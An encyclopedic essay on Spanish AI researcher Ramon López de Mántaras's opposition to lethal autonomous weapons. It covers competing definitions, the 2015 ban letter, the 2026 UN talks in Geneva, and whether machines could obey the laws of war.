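# Ramon López de Mántaras's opposition to lethal autonomous weapons

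## The researcher and the weapons he opposes

Ramon López de Mántaras is a Spanish computer scientist who has worked in artificial intelligence since the mid-1970s and is a pioneer of the field in Spain. He holds a doctorate in physics from the Paul Sabatier University in Toulouse, a master's degree in computer engineering from the University of California, Berkeley, and a second doctorate, in computer science, from the Polytechnic University of Barcelona. He founded and formerly directed the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the CSIC, Spain's national research council. According to a barcelona.cat interview with him, *A good artificial intelligence system would anticipate the outbreak*, he has written almost three hundred scientific articles and studies how computers and humanoid robots can learn from experience and what AI can do in music. In his essays he argues for systems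 that combine learning from data with explicit reasoning from knowledge.

He also opposes lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack people without a human decision. He doubts that machines can obey the laws of war, and he thinks that handing them the decision to kill would be wrong even if they could. The scope of his opposition depends on what counts as such a weapon, and governments have struggled to agree on a definition. They have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In October 2025, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed the definition among the main points of disagreement.

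### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. It is lethal when the targets are people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026). After a person switches the system on, its sensors measure properties such as heat, movement, shape or speed. The system compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person who activates it has therefore chosen a type of target and a place to look for it, but probably will not know who or what will trigger the strike, or exactly when. This process does not require AI,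 and some weapons that use it are crude.

A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon, however far away the pilot sits. In *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas*, published in the same issue of the Spanish journal *Papeles* as an essay on AI by López de Mántaras, Tica Font (2024) splits an attack into five tasks: searching for possible targets, fixing on one, tracking it, deciding to attack, and attacking. In conventional systems, soldiers keep the two critical tasks, fixing on a target and deciding to attack, and so does a drone pilot. By the same test, a missile that steers itself towards a target someone has already picked is not an autonomous weapon either. The ICRC likewise excludes weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigation or in locking on to a pre-defined target.

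Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition, because a person still has to order the strike. The ICRC calls such programs decision-support systems and lists them separately from autonomous weapons in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. The distinction is less clear in practice, since an officer who accepts every recommendation without examining it exercises little judgment.

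Automatic missile defences are harder to classify. A warship's close-in defence detects an incoming missile by radar and fires once the missile comes within a certain distance, without waiting for an order, because there is no time for one. Font calls this an automatic weapon and keeps "autonomous" for systems that run on neural networks, which are programs that learn from large amounts of data. She separates the two because engineers write the rules of an automatic system and can find and correct the faulty rule when it fails, whereas nobody can say which artificial neuron in a trained network went wrong. She adds that an operator has a limited time to stop an automatic system but cannot stop an autonomous one.

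The ICRC draws the line elsewhere, defining close-in defences as autonomous weapons or as weapons with autonomous modes. They are tolerable because militaries typically use them against missiles and other plainly military objects, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a human supervisor who can intervene. This seems a more reliable way to distinguish missile defences from the weapons López de Mántaras has in mind. Font's test has an uncomfortable result for one of her own examples, the sentry guns that she reports South Korea and Israel have stationed on their borders. These turrets distinguish people from animals by height, body shape or speed, warn the intruder, and fire if the intruder does not retreat. Font counts them as automatic because they follow fixed rules, even though they can shoot a person without anyone giving the order.

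The landmine is the hardest case to classify. The ICRC considers it an "unsophisticated" autonomous weapon, because someone lays it and walks away, and whoever steps on it triggers the strike. The philosophers of technology Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, classify it as merely automatic, because it reacts to a trigger and pursues no goal. They say an autonomous system must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, in a changing environment, without another agent stepping in. Both positions are coherent, since the ICRC looks at what the human has given up, while Taddeo and Blanchard look at what the machine can do. Someone who objects that nobody decided to kill this particular person will find the mine much like an autonomous armed drone, but the worry that machines will misjudge a scene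 hardly applies to a mine, which makes no judgements.

Official definitions vary even more, and sometimes conveniently. Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve of them, published between 2012 and 2020:

| State | What makes a weapon autonomous |
|---|---|
| United States (2012) | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human input, even if a supervisor can override it |
| Netherlands (2017) | It selects and engages targets that match preset criteria, and no human can stop the attack after launch |
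| France (2016) | It operates with no human supervision at all and no link to the chain of command |
| United Kingdom (2018) | It understands "higher-level intent and direction" |
| China (2018) | It is lethal, acts without human control, cannot be switched off, kills indiscriminately and evolves by learning |

The American definition covers weapons already in service. France said the systems it was describing "do not currently exist", and Taddeo and Blanchard think AI is very unlikely to reach the British threshold. A government that defines autonomous weapons so narrowly can renounce them without giving anything up. Taddeo and Blanchard quote the campaign group Article 36, which complained that Britain could look progressive by saying it had no plans to acquire such weapons, without constraining its weapons development at all.

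Loitering munitions are small armed drones that circle over an area until a target appears. Whether one meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether it selects its own target. Font describes them as weapons whose operator stays involved throughout and makes the decision to attack, while the ICRC says that "certain" loitering munitions fit its definition. Both can be right, because some models may be able to select their own targets and others not. RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, cites the LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that American forces used against Iran in February 2026, as evidence that the problem is no longer theoretical. It describes a drone that navigates autonomously towards a target and explodes on impact. Autonomous navigation alone does not meet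 the ICRC's definition, and it is unclear whether the LUCAS chooses its own target.

The Geneva talks have since moved towards a broad definition. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts worked from a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that covered any system which "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a human had only set the target's parameters beforehand. In early September 2026 the group adopted a final version by consensus; AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. A loitering munition that can choose its own targets would seem to count even if its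 operators usually choose for it. The chair also distinguished between a particular enemy formation that soldiers have identified and a whole class of targets from which the machine picks, and a weapon that picks within a class is still covered.

### Human control and the three rules

Many opponents of these weapons prefer to frame their position as a call to keep meaningful human control rather than as a call for a ban. Under this standard, a person must understand and decide on an attack, not merely approve it, though states and scholars dispute what the standard demands. Taddeo and Blanchard distinguish autonomy from control. A machine may need no human help to do its task and still operate under someone's control, so the question of how much control people ought to keep remains open however capable the machine becomes.

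The Geneva draft of December 2025 used a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and attached a list of measures. A human must assess the legal obligations. Commanders must limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and must make sure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission, for instance by learning. They must also be able to deactivate it in time, or fit it with a way to disable itself. Most of these measures control the conditions in which the weapon operates, and they do not require anyone to look at a given target and decide whether to attack it.

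The same list would have limited the weapons to military objects, but that restriction had been removed by the summer of 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported the control measures but objected to the removal and to the lack of any prohibition on weapons that target people. Under that text, a weapon could arguably choose its own human victims within an agreed area and time and still be under "control". Some governments want an even looser standard. Turkey said on record in September that references to control should not be read as requiring constant, direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, Russia said that states should decide for themselves what forms control takes.

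López de Mántaras has come close to this subject in *¿Qué es la inteligencia artificial?*, which he wrote with Pere Brunet, a retired professor at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia and a researcher at the Centre Delàs, a peace research centre. López de Mántaras and Brunet (2024) write that AI systems always make some errors, and that this is harmless enough when someone checks the output, as people do with a machine translation. In critical uses, such as medical diagnosis and military applications, they call it indispensable that an expert review the result and take responsibility for the final decision. They do not use the phrase "meaningful human control", but an autonomous weapon cannot meet their requirement, since no one reviews the machine's choice of target before it strikes.

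The legal side of the debate rests on three rules from international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. López de Mántaras briefly explains each rule in *Intel·ligència artificial* (2022), an article in the Catalan journal *Revista de Tecnologia*.

Distinction, which he calls "discrimination", is the rule that attacks may be aimed at combatants and military objects, but never at civilians or people who surrender. His explanation includes the difficult task of telling a combatant who is surrendering from one who is about to attack.

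Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage expected from it. López de Mántaras describes it as the question of how far collateral damage is acceptable. That description is fair but incomplete, because the law sets no fixed limit on civilian harm, and how much is acceptable depends on the military advantage the attacker expects.

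Precaution is the duty to take feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm. López de Mántaras describes it as minimising the number of victims. He thinks it would be almost impossible for AI systems to comply with any of the three principles.

### Why a sceptic about superintelligence worries about weapons

In the 2022 article, López de Mántaras writes in Catalan that "the real problems are already here" with AI. He lists the loss of privacy and mass surveillance, the autonomy of systems ("in particular autonomous weapons"), excessive trust in what AI can do, biased algorithms, and systems that cannot justify their decisions in terms people understand. He does not expect machines to outgrow human control, and he writes that the danger is not the technological singularity, the hypothetical moment at which AI far surpasses human intelligence.

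He has kept to this ranking. In *Myths and realities of artificial intelligence*, published on barcelona.cat in July 2023, he added manipulation and the excessive power of a few big technology companies to his list of concerns. He also suggested that talk of a distant apocalypse may be self-serving, a way "to distract us from the real problems", and wrote that many experts see a need to regulate AI and even to prohibit its use in cases of extreme risk, "such as lethal weapons". His essay with Brunet, from the winter of 2023/24, has nearly the same list, with weapons as the example of autonomous systems that people can turn against other people.

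By his own account, López de Mántaras is alarmed by intelligent weapons because he has a low opinion of machine intelligence. AI systems have what he calls, after the philosopher Daniel Dennett, competence without understanding. They lack common-sense knowledge, the everyday grasp of how things and people behave. A system may recognise a person standing in front of a wall, he writes, and not know that people cannot walk through walls. The public sees a spectacular result in one task and assumes that the machine could do almost anything. The weapon to fear is therefore a limited one that its owners trust too much. The real problem, he says in the 2022 article, is Dr Frankenstein and not the monster, by which he means that the more autonomy people give these systems, the more responsibility their designers and programmers should bear.

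In 2022 López de Mántaras described AI as a set of programs each good at a single task, which no longer fits the general-purpose models of 2026. His worry about weapons can still hold, because it requires only that machines misread some situations in which a mistake kills someone. It also doesn't depend on his being right about superintelligence, so someone who thinks a future superintelligence is a serious danger can agree with everything he has written about weapons.

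The claim that the weapons are "already here" is harder to assess because it depends on the definition, which he does not give in the 2022 article. It was false under the old French or British definition when he wrote it, but under the ICRC's it had been true for as long as armies have laid mines. His three rules and his talk of a decision to kill, however, concern weapons aimed at people, and the ICRC is more cautious about how far those are already in use. It says that, apart from mines, militaries typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and it urges states to ban those that target people before anyone develops them. The border turrets that Font describes suggest that such weapons may already have been developed.

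## The open letters and declarations calling for a ban

The most explicit call for a ban that López de Mántaras signed is an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented it in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main meetings. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, helped organise the letter and manages the signatures.

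The evidence that he signed is the list of signatories, which Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots* reproduces from the institute's website. His entry lists him as director of the CSIC's AI institute, which suggests that he signed while he still ran it. It also lists him as a former president of the board of trustees of IJCAI, the conference where the letter came out. The list does not show when he signed or which of the letter's arguments convinced him.

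### What the 2015 letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It gave the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet preset criteria and kills them. It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

The word "offensive" narrows the demand considerably, and the signatories did not define it. The ban would presumably still allow a warship's close-in missile defence. But whether a gun is offensive depends largely on where its owner puts it. A state that installs a sentry turret on its own border will call it defensive, so it could sign a ban worded this way and keep the turret.

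The signatories called for a ban to prevent an arms race. They wrote that AI had reached a point where autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, so every significant power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would eventually reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords, who would find them ideal for assassinations, subduing a population or killing members of one ethnic group. The signatories also wanted to protect their own field. They wrote that most AI researchers do not want to build weapons, and that those who do could tarnish the field and provoke a backlash that would deprive society of some of AI's benefits.

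Neither of López de Mántaras's two main arguments appears in the letter. The signatories did not discuss whether a machine could obey the laws of war, and they did not claim that handing over the decision to kill is wrong in itself. They mentioned, but did not settle, the familiar dispute over whether replacing soldiers with machines is good because it reduces the owner's casualties or bad because it makes going to war easier. Someone who expected autonomous weapons to fight more lawfully than soldiers could have signed in good conscience. That probably helped the letter attract so many signatories, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, from whom López de Mántaras takes the idea of competence without understanding.

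On 29 July 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, announced in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others had signed the letter. By 15 January 2016 there were 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). In 2017 CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, put the number of researchers at just over 3,100, so most of the researchers who had signed by then did so in the first six months. The total number of signatories has since reached 34,378, by the institute's count.

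Eleven years later, the letter's forecast looks roughly right about the timing, but autonomous weapons are not yet as widespread as the Kalashnikovs to which it compared them. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with people still controlling them from a distance.

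### Later appeals

López de Mántaras has no confirmed part in the Future of Life Institute's later appeals. The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) state, in one of 23 principles, that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", which is much weaker than a ban. There is no confirmation that he signed them.

López de Mántaras did not sign the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). Its signatories were founders and heads of AI and robotics companies, including four from Spain. The letter implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers" but did not demand a ban, although the Spanish magazine La Marea presented it that way in *Líderes del ámbito tecnológico firman una carta para pedir la prohibición*. The letter also warned that combat would move faster than people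 can comprehend and that hackers could turn the weapons to other ends, two concerns that the 2015 signatories had not raised.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is closer to his own views. Its signers agreed that people should never leave "the decision to take a human life" to a machine, with no exception for defensive weapons. They called for laws against lethal autonomous weapons and promised that in the meantime they would not help to develop, make, trade or use them. When the institute announced the pledge in Stockholm that July, 2,400 individuals and over 160 companies and organisations supported it (Future of Life Institute, 2018). They included EurAI, the European AI association, of which López de Mántaras is a fellow (the 2015 list uses its older name, ECCAI). The announcement does not name him as an individual supporter, and whether he signed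 the pledge himself is unconfirmed.

### From the Barcelona Declaration to the 2018 paper

In March 2017 López de Mántaras and Luc Steels, an AI researcher at the Catalan research institution ICREA, organised a debate in Barcelona that led to the Barcelona Declaration on the proper development and use of AI in Europe. According to Biocat's *Global experts agree on declaration for proper use and development*, they promoted the declaration to commit anyone who designs or uses AI to prudence, transparency, responsibility and reliability. They also wanted European funders to invest more in the field. The declaration calls for rules on autonomous systems but does not mention weapons. Those rules could apply equally to an armed drone or a self-driving car, so the declaration is little evidence of his views on weapons.

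A year later, in their paper about the declaration, Steels and López de Mántaras warned explicitly that autonomous weapons would lead to an arms race and make it easier to resort to violence, unless there was a worldwide consensus against them and developers refused to take part. The 2015 signatories had made the same argument but mentioned the lower threshold for war only in passing, whereas in the paper it is one of the two dangers.

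The worry that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for going to war is reasonable, since a government that risks none of its own soldiers faces less political opposition to fighting. But the same is true of cruise missiles and piloted drones, which the 2015 signatories did not ask to ban. Autonomy adds scale, because the number of attacks a country can run at once is no longer limited by its number of pilots.

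Refusal by developers has proved a weak safeguard. Google's DeepMind signed the 2018 pledge, but in February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to design AI for weapons. A year later, responding to an ultimatum from the US Department of War, Tegmark said that people's safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked for legislation. Refusal also works only if nearly everyone refuses, because a few willing firms can build the weapons using computer vision or navigation research published for civilian purposes.

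Other writers made the case at greater length in *IDEES*, a Catalan journal that devoted an issue to AI in 2020. Walsh described a growing political movement for a ban and, in *Killer robots*, counted 28 countries that had asked the UN to prohibit the weapons pre-emptively. Roser Martínez-Quirante and Joaquín Rodríguez-Álvarez contributed an article on the "dark side" of AI. Rodríguez-Álvarez cites it in the Spanish journal *Papeles* when he warns that people could lose control of armed conflict to machines that kill on their own.

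His later remarks are more guarded than the letter he signed. In July 2023 he attributed the call for a prohibition to other experts, though he plainly sympathised. He and Brunet call expert review indispensable, but such a review is a condition on military AI, not a ban on it. Both texts predate the drafts that governments argued over in 2025 and 2026, so they do not show whether he would accept the compromises in those drafts.

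### Could a ban work?

The 2015 signatories were encouraged by precedents in other sciences. They wrote that chemists and biologists had supported agreements that "successfully prohibited chemical and biological weapons", and that most physicists had supported the treaty against blinding lasers.

Bans on chemical and biological weapons have a mixed record. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 visit factories, and in 2023 they confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. The biological weapons treaty of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after signing it.

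Autonomous weapons would be at least as hard to inspect as biological ones. A chemical arsenal needs precursors, reactors and storage tanks, which an inspector can find and count. But a drone that chooses its own targets may differ from one that waits for a pilot's order only in its software, which the owner can change after the inspectors have left. The wreckage may not reveal whether a person or a program chose the target. The 2018 pledge acknowledges much of this, saying that these weapons are quite different from nuclear, chemical and biological ones and that the international community "lacks the technical tools and global governance systems to manage" an arms race. The pledge gives this as a reason to prevent the race from starting, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone could enforce the treaty.

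The landmine ban is a better model for campaigners, because it never relied much on inspection. Canada and its partners negotiated it outside the CCW in 1997, after the CCW failed to agree on a complete ban, and more than 160 states joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the treaty still made mines disreputable, and the legal trade in them almost stopped. The treaty has been weakest where governments feel most threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave.

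Most armies could also do without mines. Autonomous drones may be harder to give up, because a drone that finds its own target keeps working when the enemy jams the radio link to its pilot. An army that faces heavy jamming has a strong reason to want such drones, whatever other countries think of them.

A ban would probably address the early steps of the arms-race argument best and the last step least. It could discourage states from mass-producing weapons that hunt people and selling them openly, and the Kalashnikov spread through state factories. It could do much less to stop a small group from putting freely available software on a commercial drone. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR in November 2026 that some autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or even build, including for individuals and criminal groups. If she is right, part of the danger no longer depends on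 state arsenals, and a treaty between states would come late to address it.

### The UN talks after November 2026

So far, resistance from major powers has done more to prevent a ban than the difficulty of inspection has. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement. UNA-UK, a British member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, reported that the vast majority of the 82 countries at a 2018 meeting wanted to begin work on a binding instrument. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those opposed to a ban.

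UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for launching treaty negotiations, and the CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding treaty within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a slower plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Russia delayed the opening by objecting to the agenda, NPR reported, and the United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines.

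Løvold reconstructs how delegates then cut back the text. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of his account of the closed sessions is hearsay, but he gives a specific sequence of drafts. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday they were discussing a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone by half past three.

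The members finally agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, which may be binding or optional, again by consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement", ABC News reported, though she allowed that the glass might be half empty. On paper, the agreement goes slightly further than the previous mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. But about eleven weeks after the expert group adopted its text in September, governments could not agree even to use the word "negotiate". The worldwide consensus that Steels and López de Mántaras called for in 2018 still does not exist, and the consensus rule in Geneva gives states that oppose binding rules a veto.

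Spain has supported a binding treaty without leading the effort to get one. It was not among the 30 countries that the 2018 pledge lists as favouring a ban, nor among the seven that asked for a treaty within a year. But in March 2023 it joined the other governments at the Ibero-American Summit in calling for a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere, as they did with landmines. A treaty without Russia and the United States might still stigmatise the weapons, but it would fit badly with the argument in the open letter that López de Mántaras signed in 2015. If a single major power is enough to start an arms race, a treaty without two of them cannot be expected to prevent one, and its supporters would need other reasons for wanting it.

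## Can a machine obey the laws of war?

One such reason would be that no army could use autonomous weapons lawfully, and López de Mántaras comes close to saying so. In his 2022 article, he writes that distinction, proportionality and precaution are "extraordinarily difficult to evaluate", so it would be "almost impossible" (*gairebé impossibles* in the Catalan) for AI systems controlling autonomous weapons to comply with them. He had already made this argument in English in *The Future of AI*, a BBVA OpenMind essay whose latest references date from 2018. There he also says in his own voice that the use of AI should in some cases "even be prohibited", with autonomous weapons as a clear example.

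He qualifies his claim with "almost", and in the next sentence he supposes that machines might acquire these abilities in the very long term. He is making a forecast about technology, which evidence could overturn, and does not say that a law-abiding weapon is impossible by definition.

### The argument and its support

He states the conclusion in one sentence, and most of the grounds for it are elsewhere in the article. Put together, they come to roughly this:

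1. A lawful attack requires someone to judge who is a legitimate target, how much civilian harm the military gain can justify, and how to keep that harm down.
2. Making these judgements reliably requires an understanding of the situation.
3. AI systems have skills without understanding.
4. So weapons that AI systems control can hardly comply with the law.

Most of his supporting arguments concern the third step. He says the systems lack common-sense knowledge, such as that water flows downwards, that you move an object on a string by pulling the string and not by pushing it, and that a glass fits in a cupboard but not the other way round. People use millions of such facts without noticing. He argues that a system without them cannot properly interpret what its sensors pick up and copes badly with situations that nobody foresaw. It also cannot tell causes from effects, so it may learn that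 sunrise and the cock's crow go together without learning which causes the other. He gives no battlefield examples, but one would be a man running towards a checkpoint, who may be attacking it or running away from something behind him.

López de Mántaras also objects that AI systems always make errors. He and Brunet write that the error rate depends on the problem, the data and the training but "is never zero". He adds that often not even the designers know why a system gets something right or wrong.

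Neither complaint settles the legal question. Every weapon misses sometimes. According to Brunet (2025), in *Science without a conscience*, the circle around the target in which half of laser-guided bombs land usually has a radius of 6 to 30 metres. Armies still use these bombs lawfully, so an error rate above zero cannot by itself make a weapon illegal. Unexplained decisions make errors harder to predict and correct, but none of the three rules requires an explanation. The legal question therefore depends mostly on the claim about understanding and on how large the errors are in practice.

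### What a 95% success rate means in a town

A program with a low error rate can still flag mostly civilians. Suppose, in an example that is not López de Mántaras's, that a town has 1,000 people, 10 of them combatants, and a program correctly classifies 95% of each group. On average, it flags 9.5 combatants and 49.5 of the 990 civilians, so 84% of the people it flags are civilians.

The program has not malfunctioned. Civilians are so numerous in the town that a small fraction of them outnumbers all the combatants. The result changes completely in a place where half the people are combatants:

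| Success rate for each group | Civilians among those flagged, if 10 in 1,000 are combatants | Civilians among those flagged, if 500 in 1,000 are combatants |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84% | 5% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9% | 0.1% |

A commander can therefore learn little from a success rate on a test range without also knowing where the weapon will operate. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. In the town, a person flagged by a weapon with a 95% success rate has only a 16% chance of being a combatant.

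A second check helps a good deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. A second program with the same success rate would then cut the 59 flagged people to about 9 combatants and 2.5 civilians. But both programs may misclassify a farmer with a long tool over his shoulder as a gunman, in which case the second adds nothing.

A soldier with the same error rates would do just as badly, so the arithmetic alone is not a case against machines. But soldiers can usually rely on more than one look, since they can shout, wait or move closer. A software fault also recurs in every copy of the weapon, whereas one soldier's mistake is not automatically repeated by the others.

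Cantrell (2021), a writer at the US military academy at West Point, critiques the case for a ban in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* and calls accurate discrimination difficult but not "insurmountable". That may be right, but the town shows how demanding the standard is.

### Targets with no civilians near

A weapon that misidentifies its target cannot kill a civilian if there are no civilians in the area. The Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships at close range, can be used in such conditions and, as Cantrell notes, can run with almost full autonomy. The captain who switches it on at sea has already judged that anything flying at the ship like a missile is a lawful target, so the gun only has to measure speed and course.

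This is an exception to the argument. The law requires somebody to judge the attack, and here a person has done so in advance, so the weapon does not need to understand what it is attacking. "Almost impossible" is too broad if it covers every autonomous weapon.

Even this kind of weapon can misidentify its target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistook two allied aircraft for missiles and killed three airmen. Killing them did not break the rule of distinction, because they were not civilians, but the batteries could have made the same mistake with an airliner flying nearby.

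At a briefing in September 2026, López de Mántaras called for a turn towards AI systems that are "far more specific, more transparent, more robust, more controllable", according to SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026). He was not talking about weapons, but his description fits the exception rather well, since a gun that shoots only at fast incoming objects is about as specific as a machine can be. Being specific is not enough, though, because a landmine also does only one thing, and Cantrell gives it as a prime example of an indiscriminate weapon.

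### Proportionality and precaution

Distinction is partly a sorting task, so engineers can collect examples, have experts label them and count the machine's mistakes. Proportionality does not work like this, because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. A bridge may be very valuable to an army that plans to cross the river tomorrow and worthless to it a week later. Honest and competent officers disagree about such cases, so there is no agreed set of right answers for a machine to learn from.

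Armies already use software to estimate how many civilians a particular bomb would kill in a particular place, but someone still has to decide whether the target is worth those deaths.

A commander could decide beforehand, for instance by ordering the weapon to abort if it detects any civilian. That would avoid most of the weighing of civilian harm against military value, but the weapon would still have to detect civilians, including those inside buildings. A limit that allowed some civilians to be present would go out of date as soon as the target's military value changed. In either case a person has made the judgement, but it may no longer fit the facts when the weapon strikes.

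Military officers, like machines, would find the three principles, including proportionality, "extraordinarily difficult" to evaluate, as López de Mántaras describes them. The difficulty alone therefore does not show that machines must do worse than people. To show that, he needs the claim that machines do not understand what they are weighing.

Some precautions are easy to reconcile with an autonomous weapon because people take them before launch, such as choosing a smaller warhead, attacking at night when a factory is empty, or warning the residents. But an attacker must also call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If a school bus pulls up beside a tank, a weapon out of contact with its operators has to detect the bus and recognize that striking the tank could now cause excessive harm. López de Mántaras's point about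 unforeseen situations is most persuasive in cases like this.

### Would machines do better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that critics compare machines with ideal soldiers instead of real ones. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) he argued that robots might one day break the laws of war less often than people do, because robots feel no fear or anger. They also do not need to protect themselves, so they can hold their fire while there is doubt.

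As evidence of how soldiers behave, Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians by hitting them or unnecessarily damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. He also pointed to the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew expected an attack and believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer system recorded it climbing.

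Arkin's remedy was an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and blocks it if it breaks one. But a rule against shooting civilians helps only if the robot can identify civilians. Arkin's design addresses bad motives and panic, which cause many crimes. López de Mántaras worries about robots misreading a scene, which can happen without either. Both could be right, in which case replacing soldiers with robots would prevent some unlawful killings and cause others. Whether it prevented more than it caused would depend on error rates that neither man supplies.

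But Arkin is surely right to judge robots against the soldiers they would replace. If a robot killed fewer civilians than those soldiers, its remaining errors would be a poor reason to call it unlawful. López de Mántaras wrote in 2022 that humans are still far more capable than AI in the great majority of cases, especially in situations missing from the training data, but he meant AI in general and gave no figures for combat.

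A different reply is that machines understand nothing but could still obey the laws of war. The rule of distinction protects civilians from attack, regardless of what the attacker understands. A weapon that spared surrendering soldiers as reliably as a good infantryman does would comply with the rule. Even Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" implies that the competence is real.

The best answer open to López de Mántaras is that a system needs understanding to stay competent in new situations. A system that has learned to recognise surrender from thousands of images of raised hands and white flags may not recognise it in a wounded man who cannot lift his arms. On this view, a lack of understanding is a reason to expect failures that the tests did not reveal.

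How much one can learn from tests is therefore central to the dispute. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. That is feasible, but the trials must resemble the cases that the weapon will meet in war, and an enemy will work hard to make sure they do not. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes one such failure in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). US marines spent several days helping to train a system to detect people, and then tried to reach it undetected. Two of them somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. A newer system would probably detect people moving under a box, but an enemy could still defeat it with a single trick that the testers had not thought of.

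López de Mántaras wants certifying authorities to check algorithms, much as they check food and medicines. In his lecture slides *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?* (2024), he complained that the EU's AI Act does not even mention lethal autonomous weapons.

### What AI progress has overtaken

Several claims in the 2022 article are now out of date, most plainly the claim that each AI system does a single task. López de Mántaras did write then that more generalist systems were possible in the medium term, and at the September 2026 briefing he distinguished general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Claude from specific ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. He had also argued that a network forgets how to play Go once it is trained to tell cats from dogs. Later training can still damage earlier skills, but this no longer prevents one model from doing many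 different things.

His common-sense examples are also outdated. Current chatbots can answer questions about strings, cupboards and cockerels, and can identify the cause and the effect in them.

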